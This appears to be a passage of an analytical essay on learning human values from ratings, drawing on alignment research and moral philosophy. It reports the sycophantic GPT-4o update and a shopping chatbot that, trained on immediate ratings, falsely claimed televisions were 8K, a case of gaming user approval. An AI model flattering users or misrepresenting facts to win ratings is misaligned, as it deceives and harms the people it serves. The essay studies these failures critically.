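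OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. In an early assessment, OpenAI concluded that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made the changes together, nobody can say how much the feedback signal contributed to the problem.

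The ratings also misled OpenAI in deciding whether to release the update. Users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were mostly worried about tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It sided with the users and released the update, which it later described as the wrong call, and it promised to let such concerns block a release even when the numbers looked good. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had said that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. That earlier plan still depends on ratings being reliable if they are collected at the right time, while the later promise gives weight to judgements that no rating had captured.

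### Handing over a moral judgement

A user can also approve of a conversation in which her own values play no part in the decision. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They used a language model to classify the conversations so that no researcher had to read them. When they checked its ratings against human labels, more than 95% were within one step on a four-step severity scale.

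They define *value judgement distortion* as what happens when someone's judgements about what is good or right move away from the values she actually holds. A transcript rarely shows what those values are, so they measured the potential for distortion, which arises when a user hands her moral judgements over to the AI. They rated the potential moderate if a user regularly asked Claude for verdicts, such as whether she was a good person, and severe if she did so systematically, for example by saying that she trusted only its ethical guidance. In a typical case, a user described a quarrel with a partner, Claude called the partner manipulative or toxic, and the user accepted the verdict.

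Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and moderate ones in about 1 in 210. Sharma and colleagues also looked for *reality distortion*, in which Claude might lead a user into false beliefs, and *action distortion*, in which a user hands over a decision that depends on her values, such as what to write to an estranged sister. They found moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

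To measure approval, they used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for value judgement, action or reality distortion. When a conversation contained signs that the user had adopted Claude's judgement or acted on its advice, approval fell well below average for value judgement and action distortion. It stayed above average for reality distortion, apparently because people who had come to believe something false didn't know it.

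There is little evidence that users see through bad advice once they have lived with it. Sharma and colleagues often relied on users' expressions of regret to identify distortion that had taken effect, and users who have just expressed regret seldom give a thumbs-up. The researchers also found no case of value judgement distortion that had taken effect among the 1.5 million conversations. The higher approval in the other cases doesn't depend on spotting regret, but people who leave feedback may be unusual, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated an answer that turned the question back to them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may simply like to defer.

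A reward model also doesn't always favour the answers users approve of. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over a user's judgement. When they selected the answers it scored highest from up to 32 candidates, such behaviour became neither much more nor much less common. The reward model didn't favour these answers, as users apparently did, but it offered little protection against them.

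Some users regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. The summaries of these conversations, which do not quote users exactly, include the phrase "it wasn't me". That is close to the nurse's "I couldn't put my name to it", an objection that a thumbs-down doesn't record.

### Liking an AI less and wanting it more

Randomised trials can show whether the AI itself causes ratings and well-being to diverge. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how warm and personal a language model was by adding a *steering vector*, a set of numbers, to its internal calculations. They used five strengths of the vector, from −1, which made the model cold and formal, through 0, which left it unchanged, to +1, which made it behave most like someone seeking a friendship.

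They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of these doses and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half talked about personal and emotional matters and half about politics. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

After the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Each week, participants felt sadder that their conversations were over, and this sadness grew faster among those with a warm version. At the end of the month, people who had used a warm version rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek companionship from an AI in future.

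Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking, a pattern known from addiction research. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person developed this pattern. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI, so some of it may reflect an ordinary dislike of endings.

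The warm versions lifted people's mood slightly more during each conversation, by about 2.5 points out of 100. After a month, they had made no discernible difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social contact). People who had talked about their feelings had very slightly worse emotional health than those who had talked about politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation.

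A developer relying on first impressions would have chosen a warm version, probably the one at +0.5, which scored highest for both appeal and attachment. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about +0.3. The trial can't show the effects of longer use, and because its participants came from the general population, it may also have missed effects on particularly lonely people.

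### Asking again after the outcome

A defender of ratings can reply that most of these failures come from asking people too early. Chatbots' advantage in ratings does tend to shrink with time. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) reports a trial in which people said how likely they were to recommend a chatbot that helped them set goals. Right after using it, they rated it 0.86 standard deviations higher than a control group rated its own activity. Two weeks later, the difference was 0.32.

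Liang and colleagues built a training method on this idea. Someone who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Training on such ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for raising false hopes. In one of their examples, a customer needed an 8K television, and none of the three on offer was 8K. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them were.

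Their remedy, called *hindsight simulation*, has the person give the rating after seeing a simulated outcome. A language model simulates what the customer would buy and whether it would meet the requirement. The chatbot can't improve its score by exaggerating, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on how good it made the product sound. During training, a language model also stood in for the customer and gave the ratings.

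To test the result, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots. The participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. The researchers also scored how well each buyer had been served. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $800 when the cheapest suitable item was $600 scored 0.75.

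| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, customers could hardly tell the two chatbots apart. Afterwards the difference was large, and it was due entirely to what the chatbots had learned from. This strongly supports the defender's reply, at least where customers can check whether the outcome was good.

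Recommender systems, which choose what to show people next, have used survey answers for years. According to a 2021 post by YouTube vice-president Cristos Goodrow, YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos they have watched with stars, and trains a model to predict the ratings everyone else would have given. *CALMRec* (2026) describes a more cautious design. Its recommender predicts several kinds of immediate response, such as clicks, and combines them in a weighted sum. The designers choose the weights so that satisfaction measured later doesn't fall below a minimum. A minimum should be less vulnerable to Goodhart's law than a target, since the system gains nothing by raising the satisfaction score further above it.

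### What a later rating leaves out

Delaying the rating helps only if the person giving it eventually finds out what happened. The users who had adopted false beliefs kept rating their conversations highly. Suppose the hospice tells the nurse that a volunteer sat with her patient to the end, when in fact he died alone. She will rate that night highly the next morning and just as highly a year later. Simulating the outcome would help, because the simulation could show her that nobody was with him, but its designer would have to know beforehand that she cares about this.

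In the shopping experiment, the researchers knew what the customer wanted because they told participants which feature to look for and ranked the suitable products by price. In real life, somebody has to decide which consequences to show and how far ahead to look. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) suggests looking days or weeks ahead at outcomes such as regret, progress towards goals, the quality of relationships and the accuracy of beliefs. This list is better than immediate satisfaction alone, but it leaves open how to weigh the outcomes against each other, such as how much regret to accept for a better relationship.

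A product can also do harm that its ratings don't measure. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people used a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot for three weeks. The sycophantic group continued to feel better understood by their chatbot, but reported less satisfaction with their interactions with other people than the neutral group did. More ratings of the chatbot, even later ones, would not have revealed this.

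The person may change in the meantime as well. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which sharing feelings with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. The nurse could change in a similar way if the hospice brings in the software that fills gaps in charts. She might find it intolerable in January and give it a one, then stop noticing it by July and give it a four. She may have realised that the blank boxes never mattered, or six months of convenience may have weakened a standard she would once have defended. A rule of relying on the later score would count the change as an improvement in both cases.

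A late rating still leaves out the reason for the score. The nurse might give a two to a night when her patient died frightened despite everything she did, and also to an uneventful night she spent wishing she were at home. She would go through the first night again and not the second, but a system that learned from her scores would treat them as equally good reasons to send her home.

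## The argument that meaning and integrity are felt from the inside

Critics of preference-based alignment would say that the nurse's two scores leave out how each night mattered to her as she lived through it. Many of these critics draw on phenomenology, and their central idea is *felt value*, the way we experience something as mattering, demanding something or being beneath us before we rank any options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that the nurse preferred to leave the box blank because she saw that an entry would be dishonest, and phenomenologists add that she saw this by feeling it.

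### How a feeling could reveal what matters

Wanting something doesn't show that it is worth wanting. A miser first wants money for what it buys, then comes to love it for its own sake and makes sacrifices to keep it. Franz Brentano used this example in an 1889 lecture in Vienna, published in English as *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1902). He argued that something is good if it is right to love it, whether or not anyone does. By "love" he meant every favourable attitude, from a mild liking to a firm decision.

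Brentano thought that people can sometimes feel that their love is right. We like certain flavours by instinct, and if another species liked different ones, we would call it a matter of taste. But if that species loved error for its own sake and hated understanding, we would think it had gone wrong. He compared instinctive liking to a prejudice, which may feel certain, and love felt to be right to a self-evident truth.

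Brentano's account fits the nurse's dismay on the morning after she clicks "accept" well, because he observed that people often love something while admitting that it doesn't deserve their love. But he gave an observer no way to tell which response is right. He said only that everyone can recognise the difference in their own experience, and a contented miser may feel as sure as Brentano did that what he loves deserves it.

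Edmund Husserl, Brentano's student and the founder of phenomenology, tried to explain how we could learn anything from a feeling. According to Jardine's *Edmund Husserl* (2020), Husserl began by separating sensations, such as the pain in a burnt hand, from feelings about something, such as joy at good news. When a man's stare and clenched fists frighten us, we experience him as threatening, rather than noticing the fists and then, separately, an unpleasant sensation.

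In a manuscript from 1910, Husserl compared such feelings to perception. In his example, a visitor enters an unfamiliar house and likes a velvet rug at once, partly because it looks pleasant to touch. Stroking it may confirm the impression, or the rug may turn out to smell stale. The liking develops over time, as our view of an object does when we walk round it, and it includes expectations that later experience can fulfil or disappoint. People can therefore be unsure what they feel about something, and find out more by attending to it.

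Husserl also distinguished looking at a picture with delight from judging it beautiful as a critic would, in a passage quoted in Jewish Philosophy Place's *Affect & Phenomenology* (2014). A satisfaction survey always records a judgement. The nurse has to step back from the night to score it, even if she fills in the survey at the bedside.

### Features that a ranking can lose

The nurse feels that she must not fill in the box, a kind of demand that liking a rug doesn't involve. The German phenomenologist Max Scheler made such demands central to ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Scheler* (2011), he thought people experience a moral demand as what "I" ought to do, and not merely what anyone ought to do. The American philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum later described a similar "reflexive felt demand". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral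 Phenomenology*, he meant a demand that seems to come from a person's circumstances, not her preferences, and that she feels is addressed to her. Wanting to help her colleague and go home doesn't weaken the demand the nurse feels.

Felt values also differ in depth, which is distinct from intensity. Brentano had argued that "better" can't mean "deserving more intense love", because anyone about to rejoice in something good would then have to work out how much joy to save for everything else. Scheler thought values have ranks, which people feel through how long and how deeply those values fulfil them. From lowest to highest, his ranks are pleasure, utility, vitality, culture and holiness. At four in the morning the nurse may crave tea more intensely than anything else but still feel that it matters less than the man in the bed.

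Scheler believed that this order was the same for everyone, which is harder to accept. He accepted that a cow has a different value for a Hindu than for a rancher, but denied that anyone could be right to put vitality above holiness. His scale also ranks culture above vitality, yet most people would let a great painting burn to save a stranger's life. Nicolai Hartmann, who adopted much of Scheler's approach, answered that lower values can be more urgent than higher ones. That is a sensible repair, but it means people can't decide what to do from the ranking alone.

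The philosopher Charles Taylor kept the idea of depth without the fixed order. His term is *strong evaluation*, which means judging one's own desires as worthy or unworthy, as when someone holds back a cutting remark because it would be spiteful. Choosing soup over salad involves no such judgement. Taylor introduced the concept in a 1976 essay and revised it in 1985, as Meijer (2018) recounts in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*. *Charles Taylor*, from In Due Course, presents it as a step beyond Harry Frankfurt, who had argued that having desires about one's own desires is what makes someone a person. The nurse might wish her desire to go home were weaker just because the evenings would be easier. She evaluates strongly if she wishes it because she thinks the desire is unworthy of her.

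Taylor thought that emotions such as shame already contain these judgements. A situation can be shameful only for someone with a sense of what it would be to fall short, so a full description of her shame has to include her standards. *Charles Taylor on Constitutive Theory of Language and Self-Interpreting Animals* explains that, for Taylor, these aspects of emotion can be put into words but not quantified, and that putting a feeling into words may change it. The nurse might call what keeps her at the bedside guilt, realise while talking to a friend that it is closer to love, and feel it differently from then on. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, Taylor adds that a mistake about oneself can be a kind of self-delusion as well as a false belief, and that this affects the quality of what one feels.

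People have feelings about their feelings. Suppose a nurse is relieved that a patient died early enough for her to catch the last bus, then feels ashamed of her relief. An observer who recorded only the relief would misjudge her. Guardascione argues in *Approbation and Disapprobation in Husserl's Phenomenology* that approving or disapproving of our own feelings can reveal what we care about.

Between them, these philosophers describe five features of felt value, and a ranking of options can lose all of them.

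| Feature | What the nurse experiences at the blank box | What a ranking of the two options keeps |
|---|---|---|
| It is about something | The entry strikes her as a lie | That she prefers the blank box, but not what she objects to in the entry |
| It makes a demand | She must not do it, whatever she would like | That refusing comes above complying |
| It has depth | Signing would be beneath her | At most, how strongly she prefers to refuse |
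| It stretches over time | The entry would betray years of honest charts, and she would have to stand by it tomorrow | Only the present choice, unless each option is a whole history |
| It is her own | She would be the one who lied | Nothing, unless the options specify who acts |

### Why it matters who fills in the box

Bernard Williams addressed the last row of the table in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), where he used two imaginary cases to argue against the view that the right act is always the one that produces the most well-being.

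George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job, and his wife has to work to support the family. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist points out that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, someone else will take the post and pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

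Jim, on a botanical expedition in South America, walks into a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers him, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If he does, the other nineteen will go free, but if he declines, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. The captives beg him to accept.

Utilitarians tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot. Williams thought they were wrong about George and probably right about Jim, but he objected to their reasoning in both cases. By their reasoning, Jim is as responsible for the deaths he fails to prevent as for one he causes, and George must drop a conviction he has built his life around whenever other people's plans change which action produces the most utility. Williams argued that this separates a person's actions from his convictions, and so attacks his integrity.

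A utilitarian can count Jim's horror at pulling the trigger as an unpleasant experience and include it among the bad consequences. Williams replied that someone who saw his own moral feelings this way, as events happening to him from outside, would already have lost his integrity. He thought people relate to the world morally partly through such feelings, including their sense of what they could live with. This brings Williams close to the phenomenologists, although his argument rests mainly on commitments.

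The nurse is in a position like George's if her colleague will fill in the box when she refuses, because the false record will then exist whatever she does. She can deplore it, as she might deplore one in a hospital she has never visited. But if she made the entry herself, it would also be a fact about her that she falsified it. She would have to lie to the inspector or confess, and when she next told a family that someone had checked on their father at two o'clock, she would know that her word was unreliable. She would regret her colleague's entry but be ashamed of her own, and shame is about something different from regret, not just a stronger form of it.

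One might object that the nurse cares more about her own moral purity than about her patients. In a later essay on moral self-indulgence, Williams argued that this charge applies to people whose thoughts are on their own virtue, and that someone can act from honesty or generosity without thinking about either. The objection would be fair if the nurse were mainly picturing herself as an honest nurse, but when she looks at the box, she thinks about the check that nobody made.

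### Why a miserable night can be worth having

The nurse's evenings at the bedside raise the question of meaning. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), the philosopher Susan Wolf points out that people do many things out of love for something they think deserves it, rather than for their own happiness or out of duty. Her examples include visiting a brother in hospital and sewing a child's costume late into the night. She writes that "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness."

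On Wolf's account, somebody who does worthwhile work but feels nothing for it is missing something, and so is somebody absorbed in an activity that isn't worth doing. In Greek myth, Sisyphus is condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever. Wolf imagines that the gods give him a drug that makes him love it. He would feel fulfilled, but she doubts that his life would have become meaningful.

Psychologists usually set aside objective worth and study the sense of meaning. In *The three meanings of meaning in life* (2016), Frank Martela and Michael Steger divide this sense into coherence, the sense that one's life is intelligible; purpose, the sense of having aims; and significance, the sense that one's life is worth living. These three senses distinguish the two nights that the nurse scored two out of five. The night her patient died frightened fits her understanding of what nurses are for (coherence).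 She was trying to stop him being alone (purpose), and she thinks it was worth doing (significance). The night she spent wishing she were at home had little of any of the three.

Happiness and meaning usually go together, but not always. In *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life* (2013), Roy Baumeister and colleagues surveyed nearly 400 American adults and examined what correlated with each after controlling for the other. Finding life easy and having enough money correlated with happiness but had little to do with meaning. Worry and stress correlated with more meaning and less happiness. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener (2014) compared 132 countries and found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, while people in poorer countries were more likely to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Differences in religiosity explained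 much of the gap in meaning.

These are correlations, and respondents decided for themselves what "meaningful" meant. The findings are still good evidence that satisfaction doesn't measure everything people value. But they support phenomenology less than they may seem to, because the researchers found the difference with numerical ratings on a questionnaire. The hospice's question about how worthwhile a night was would also distinguish the nurse's two nights.

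A high rating still wouldn't show whether she found the night worthwhile because the patient wasn't alone or because his daughter thanked her in front of the manager. This difference is essential to Wolf's account, in which meaning depends on what a person finds fulfilling.

### The argument in numbered steps

The phenomenological case against learning values from choices and ratings can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

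1. People grasp at least some of their values in feeling, before they rank any options.
2. Values grasped in this way are about something, make a demand, have depth, stretch over time and are one's own.
3. These features are part of what a person values, so nobody fully knows her values without knowing them.
4. Records of choices, comparisons and ratings leave these features out.
5. So a system needs evidence about a person's experience to know fully what she values.

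People often seem to grasp values in feeling, but not always. The nurse may feel nothing when she leaves a box blank for the fortieth time that year. Husserl himself accepted that people can like something without being moved by it. A defender of this view can reply that she would feel something if anyone pressed her to fill in the box. That is plausible, but it makes the feeling a sign of a value she already has.

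Phenomenologists also disagree about what role feeling plays when it is present. Suppose someone sees an adult mistreating a child and is outraged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that the person perceives the brutality through the outrage. Others, including Dietrich von Hildebrand, hold that the person feels the brutality first and then responds with outrage. If careful observers of their own experience can't agree on this, introspection may be less precise than they supposed. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons argue that introspection alone can't determine whether moral experience presents values as existing independently of us.

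That would be a serious problem for Scheler, who wanted to establish which values are objectively higher. It matters less for specifying the nurse's values. If the entry strikes her as a lie she must not tell, a system that serves her needs to take this into account, whether or not the demand exists independently of her.

Some felt values may not have all five features. Someone who loves jazz for its own sake may feel no demand. Her love is about something, and it may be deep and last for decades, but she does nothing wrong by skipping a concert. The list fits integrity best, and it also fits the kind of meaning Wolf describes, in which a person feels that something deserves her effort. The critics' claim is about meaning and integrity, so this premise is good enough for their purpose as long as nobody extends it to every value.

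The least secure premise is that the features are part of what she values. It is most convincing for pain. *Phenomenological Ethics* (2025), a blog essay that applies the idea to AI alignment, starts from a toothache, whose badness is part of how it feels and doesn't have to be inferred from a theory. The nurse's honesty is different. She values the chart being true and her not lying, and if a pill took away her shame for the evening, she would still want to leave the box blank. She objects partly because the lie would be hers, but that is a fact about who fills in the chart, and a system could record it without describing how it feels.

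Meaning supports this premise better, because fulfilment is one of its two ingredients on Wolf's account. A nurse who sat with the dying every week and felt nothing would lack something she herself could want. But the example of the drugged Sisyphus shows that fulfilment alone isn't enough for meaning.

*Phenomenological Ethics* also argues that a system that doesn't grasp how suffering feels might maximise scores on happiness surveys while people suffered. The danger is real, as ChatGPT's sycophantic update showed, but it comes from rewarding the score. Hospital managers, who know what pain is, have sometimes improved waiting-time figures without treating anyone sooner. The essay concedes that a system may not need to experience welfare to promote it.

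**Do records of choices leave the features out?** Economists and many moral philosophers have a strong reply to this premise. They add the missing features to the description of the options, which philosophers call *consequentialising*. A moral view on which it matters who does what can then be restated as an instruction to bring about the best outcome, because who did what counts as part of the outcome.

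Suppose the nurse's colleague will falsify five entries unless she falsifies one. Let F be the total number of false entries and M the number that she makes herself. If she cared only about the total, her utility function might be

U = −F

Complying would score −1 and refusing −5, so she should comply. But the function can give extra weight to her own entries:

U = −F − 10M

Complying now scores −1 − 10 = −11, while refusing still scores −5, so she should refuse. A ranking of outcomes can therefore represent the difference between "the false record exists" and "I falsified it".

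With a weight of 10, refusing would score −12 if her colleague were going to falsify twelve entries, so the function would favour complying. If she would refuse at any number, the function has to treat her own lies as worse than any number of other people's. Now suppose that falsifying one entry tonight would let her avoid a situation next month in which she knows she would give in and falsify two. Complying scores −11 and refusing −2 − 20 = −22, so the function favours lying now in order to lie less overall. Someone with integrity might refuse to reason like this, and the function would then have to count only the lies she tells tonight.

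Each repair works, but in *Consequentialize This* (2011) the philosopher Campbell Brown showed that no such function can represent a genuine moral dilemma, in which every option is wrong, because at least one option always ranks best or joint best. Jim may feel that he is in such a dilemma, but a function that ranks shooting as best cannot also represent it as wrong.

Consequentialising shows that a utility function can include who acts, but it doesn't help anyone find out that the nurse cares about who acts. We added the term for M because we already knew why she refused, just as a researcher had to know about promises before adding "she gave her word" to the description of Tuesday evening. So the premise is false as a claim about what a utility function can represent, but often true as a claim about what records of choices reveal.

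*The Philosophical Impossibility of Value Alignment* (2026) defends a much stronger version of the premise. It argues that training on human comparisons compresses embodied existence into rankings expressed in language. More data can't restore what is lost, the paper argues, because human meaning depends on having a body, being vulnerable and bearing the consequences of one's acts. This is close to enactivism, the view that meaning arises from a living body's interaction with its surroundings. The paper concludes that developers should give up "aligning to human values" as a framework.

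That conclusion doesn't follow. Every description loses information, but people can still find the station with a street map. The paper would have to show that what is lost changes what a system ought to do. If words can't convey what matters, the nurse can't explain herself to her colleague either, yet he understood enough from "I couldn't put my name to it" to stop asking. The paper also can't rely on Brentano or Scheler, who insisted that feelings about value could be correct, because it denies that there are stable, correct values to capture. It is more convincing when it warns that AI systems may change the values they are supposed to follow, as the gap-filling software might change the nurse's.

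Another reply appeals to what the nurse would want if she were fully informed, including about what it would be like to live through each option. These desires would presumably reflect her felt values, so a defender of preferences could accept most of what the phenomenologists say. But nobody has a record of these desires. To estimate them, the hospice would need evidence about what each option would be like for her, which is the evidence it needs according to the data claim.

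**Does it follow that a system needs evidence about experience?** Even if records of choices leave out much of what the nurse values, something other than evidence about experience might fill the gap. Sen's dinner guest and the nurse's broken promise show that choices alone don't reveal enough about what people value, but neither example depends on what anything feels like. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferentism by appealing to reasons, concepts and values that people can't trade off at a fixed rate. Their arguments don't establish the phenomenological claim, because someone could accept them all and collect people's reasons in plain words without ever asking about their experience.

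Ordinary conversation can reveal a good deal about a person's values. In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, an AI system inferred 20 people's values from their conversations, and its estimates correlated moderately with their answers to a standard questionnaire (about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). The system also answered dilemmas in each participant's voice. These answers matched participants' own views on 77% of personalised questions, compared with 25% for a version with inverted values. Some participants noticed when an answer took the right stance in the wrong tone, which suggests that being understood involved more than having their stance matched.

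Five of the 20 preferred the system's portrait of their values to the one based on their questionnaire answers. One thought it might have picked up "what I really believe versus what I want", a distinction that Taylor would recognise. But some found the system's reasoning so persuasive that they revised their view of themselves on the spot, so preferring its portrait doesn't show that the portrait was right. The paper makes a good case for asking people how an AI system's account of them feels, but it doesn't compare this with asking for their reasons, and the phenomenological claim needs that comparison.

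The claim would gain more support from a case in which the nurse's choices and reasons are both on record but still leave out something she values. The volunteer scheme could provide one. Suppose the hospice consults her first, and she says sincerely that she stays so that nobody dies alone, and that a volunteer would do just as well. On the first evening that a volunteer takes over, she goes home feeling that someone has taken something from her. Nobody could have predicted this from her past choices, because she had never had a volunteer to hand over to, or from her stated reasons, because she hadn't known she would feel this way. The feeling is the first evidence that she may have valued being the one who stayed.

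Her feeling isn't conclusive evidence. She might only be tired, or unused to a free evening, and on Husserl's account a feeling can mislead just as a glance at a rug can. Someone who defends choices as evidence of values can also reply that her behaviour will eventually reflect the feeling, because she will start turning volunteers away. She may, but that would fit distrust of volunteers just as well as a sense of loss. Someone who asked her that week what the evening had been like could have found out which it was.

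## Whether experience is the goal or only evidence of it

Suppose the nurse says that her first free evening felt like a loss. The hospice's rota software could try to remove the feeling, perhaps by sending her a note each morning about how peaceful the night had been. Or it could treat the feeling as a sign that she values being the one who stays, and offer her some of her evenings back. The notes are easier to provide and might cheer her up just as much. If so, a designer who accepts that experience is the goal should choose the notes, while one who treats experience as evidence would first want to know what the feeling was about.

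### The case for aiming at good experiences

*Hedonism* is the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and only pain is bad for them in itself. "Pleasure" here includes contentment and delight. An experience's *valence* is how good or bad it feels. Hedonists have a simple explanation of why pleasure is good. Experiences with valence "wear their value on their sleeve", as Shepherd puts it in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*. It is harder to explain why an accurate chart should be good for the nurse if it never changes how anyone feels.

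Hedonists can also point out that choices are sometimes a poor guide to how people's lives feel. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) describes an imaginary patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He never remembers the shock, so he uses the two equally often. The toasters have the same *decision utility*, the weight his choices give them, but very different *experienced utility*, how using them feels. Jeremy Bentham used "utility" in this second sense in 1789, before economists gave up on measuring pleasure.

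Kahneman and his co-authors reply that feelings of heat are just as private, yet people's reports of them vary in an orderly way with the temperature. Like heat, pleasure also has a natural zero, the point at which an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If u(t) is how someone feels at time t, they propose measuring a whole episode by adding up its moments:

total utility = ∫ u(t) dt

An hour at +2 and an hour at −1 add up to +1, in either order. This formula provably follows from three conditions: a neutral period adds nothing, improving a moment never makes the whole episode worse, and raising two episodes by the same amount for the same length of time never changes which is better.

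None of this shows that experience should be the goal. Kahneman and colleagues don't endorse Bentham's view of human motives, and they say their analysis applies only where "a separate value judgment" has already made experience the relevant criterion. The designer has to make that judgement.

Ordinary opinion gives the hedonist some support. Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, gave each of 1,128 people a short description of someone's life and asked how well it was going for that person, from 1 to 7. One described a cheerful small-town ballet teacher who had always wanted to be a star in Paris. Happy characters who hadn't got what they wanted were rated 5.57 on average, and unhappy characters who had were rated 3.71. But in a companion study, ratings also rose with achievement and with getting what one wanted, so most participants don't seem to have been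 pure hedonists. The researchers also can't be sure that the happy characters were as happy as the successful ones were successful.

### Grounding values in valence

Some people who write about alignment want to specify values in terms of valence. Gordon Worley's *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020) argues against looking for values in preferences, because values are whatever goes into a person's decision process and preferences are mostly patterns in the resulting decisions. Worley's best guess is that these inputs are valence, and that valence can be modelled as the minimisation of prediction error, the gap between what a brain expects and what it senses. Specifying values would then be a problem for neuroscience. Worley hopes that measuring closer to these inputs would leave less room for Goodhart's law.

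One reader of the agenda agreed that the brain may well use valence as a single scale for rating its options, but denied that valence is therefore the same thing as human values. That seems right, because a scale used to compare options need not be what people want from them. Another reader doubted that the source of human values would be easier to model than the values themselves, since it is much easier to predict people by studying them than by studying the evolution that produced them.

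The Qualia Research Institute, a non-profit that studies consciousness, has looked for a physical basis for valence. Its best-known hypothesis, from its co-founder Michael Johnson, is that an experience is pleasant to the extent that the mathematical structure representing it is symmetrical. If he is right, researchers might one day measure how someone feels without relying on what they report. That would remove one objection to aiming at good experiences, but it wouldn't show that good experiences are what the person wants.

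### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is a thought experiment from Nozick (1974), *The Experience Machine*, which asks readers to imagine a machine that can give them any experience they like. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. If only experience matters, they should plug in for life. Nozick thought most of us would refuse, because we want to do certain things as well as feel that we are doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. Finally, we want contact with a reality that people didn't make. In the machine, the nurse could experience a perfect night at the bedside without caring for an actual patient.

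In a later book, *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick describes a man whose children secretly detest him and whose friends only pretend to admire his work. He enjoys his life because he thinks they love and admire him, but he wants their love and would not settle for thinking that he has it. Nozick expected few people to call this a wonderful life. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, asked people about a similar man, cheerful only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Learning of the deception lowered people's ratings of whether he had a good life more than their ratings of whether he was happy, but his state of mind affected both ratings far more than the deception did.

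Nozick also objects to adding up moments. Suppose one life's happiness is rated 2, 4, 6 over three decades and another's 6, 4, 2. Both total 12, but most people would prefer the life that improves. Kahneman and his co-authors could answer that disappointment at the decline would already have lowered the later ratings, but in Nozick's comparison the totals are equal even with that disappointment included. He thinks many people would even give up some happiness to have their lives improve over time.

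### Would people really refuse?

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers reports that 66 of 79 students (84%) preferred reality when he asked them Nozick's original question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that ignored the terms of the story, such as the worry that the machine might break down.

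They may also have had *status quo bias*, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. In a 2010 paper, Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place inside a machine, and that they could now unplug. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, most should leave De Brigard's. But The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that only 54% would leave when they knew nothing about the life outside. When that life was in a maximum-security prison, 13% would leave, and when it was the life of a millionaire artist, they split evenly.

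Reversing the story doesn't remove the bias, because it makes the machine the status quo, as Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. Weijers avoided this by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and must now settle in one of them. Boris had nearly all his best experiences in the machine, and a small majority said he should choose it. Rowland then repeated the question but made the two lives equally happy.

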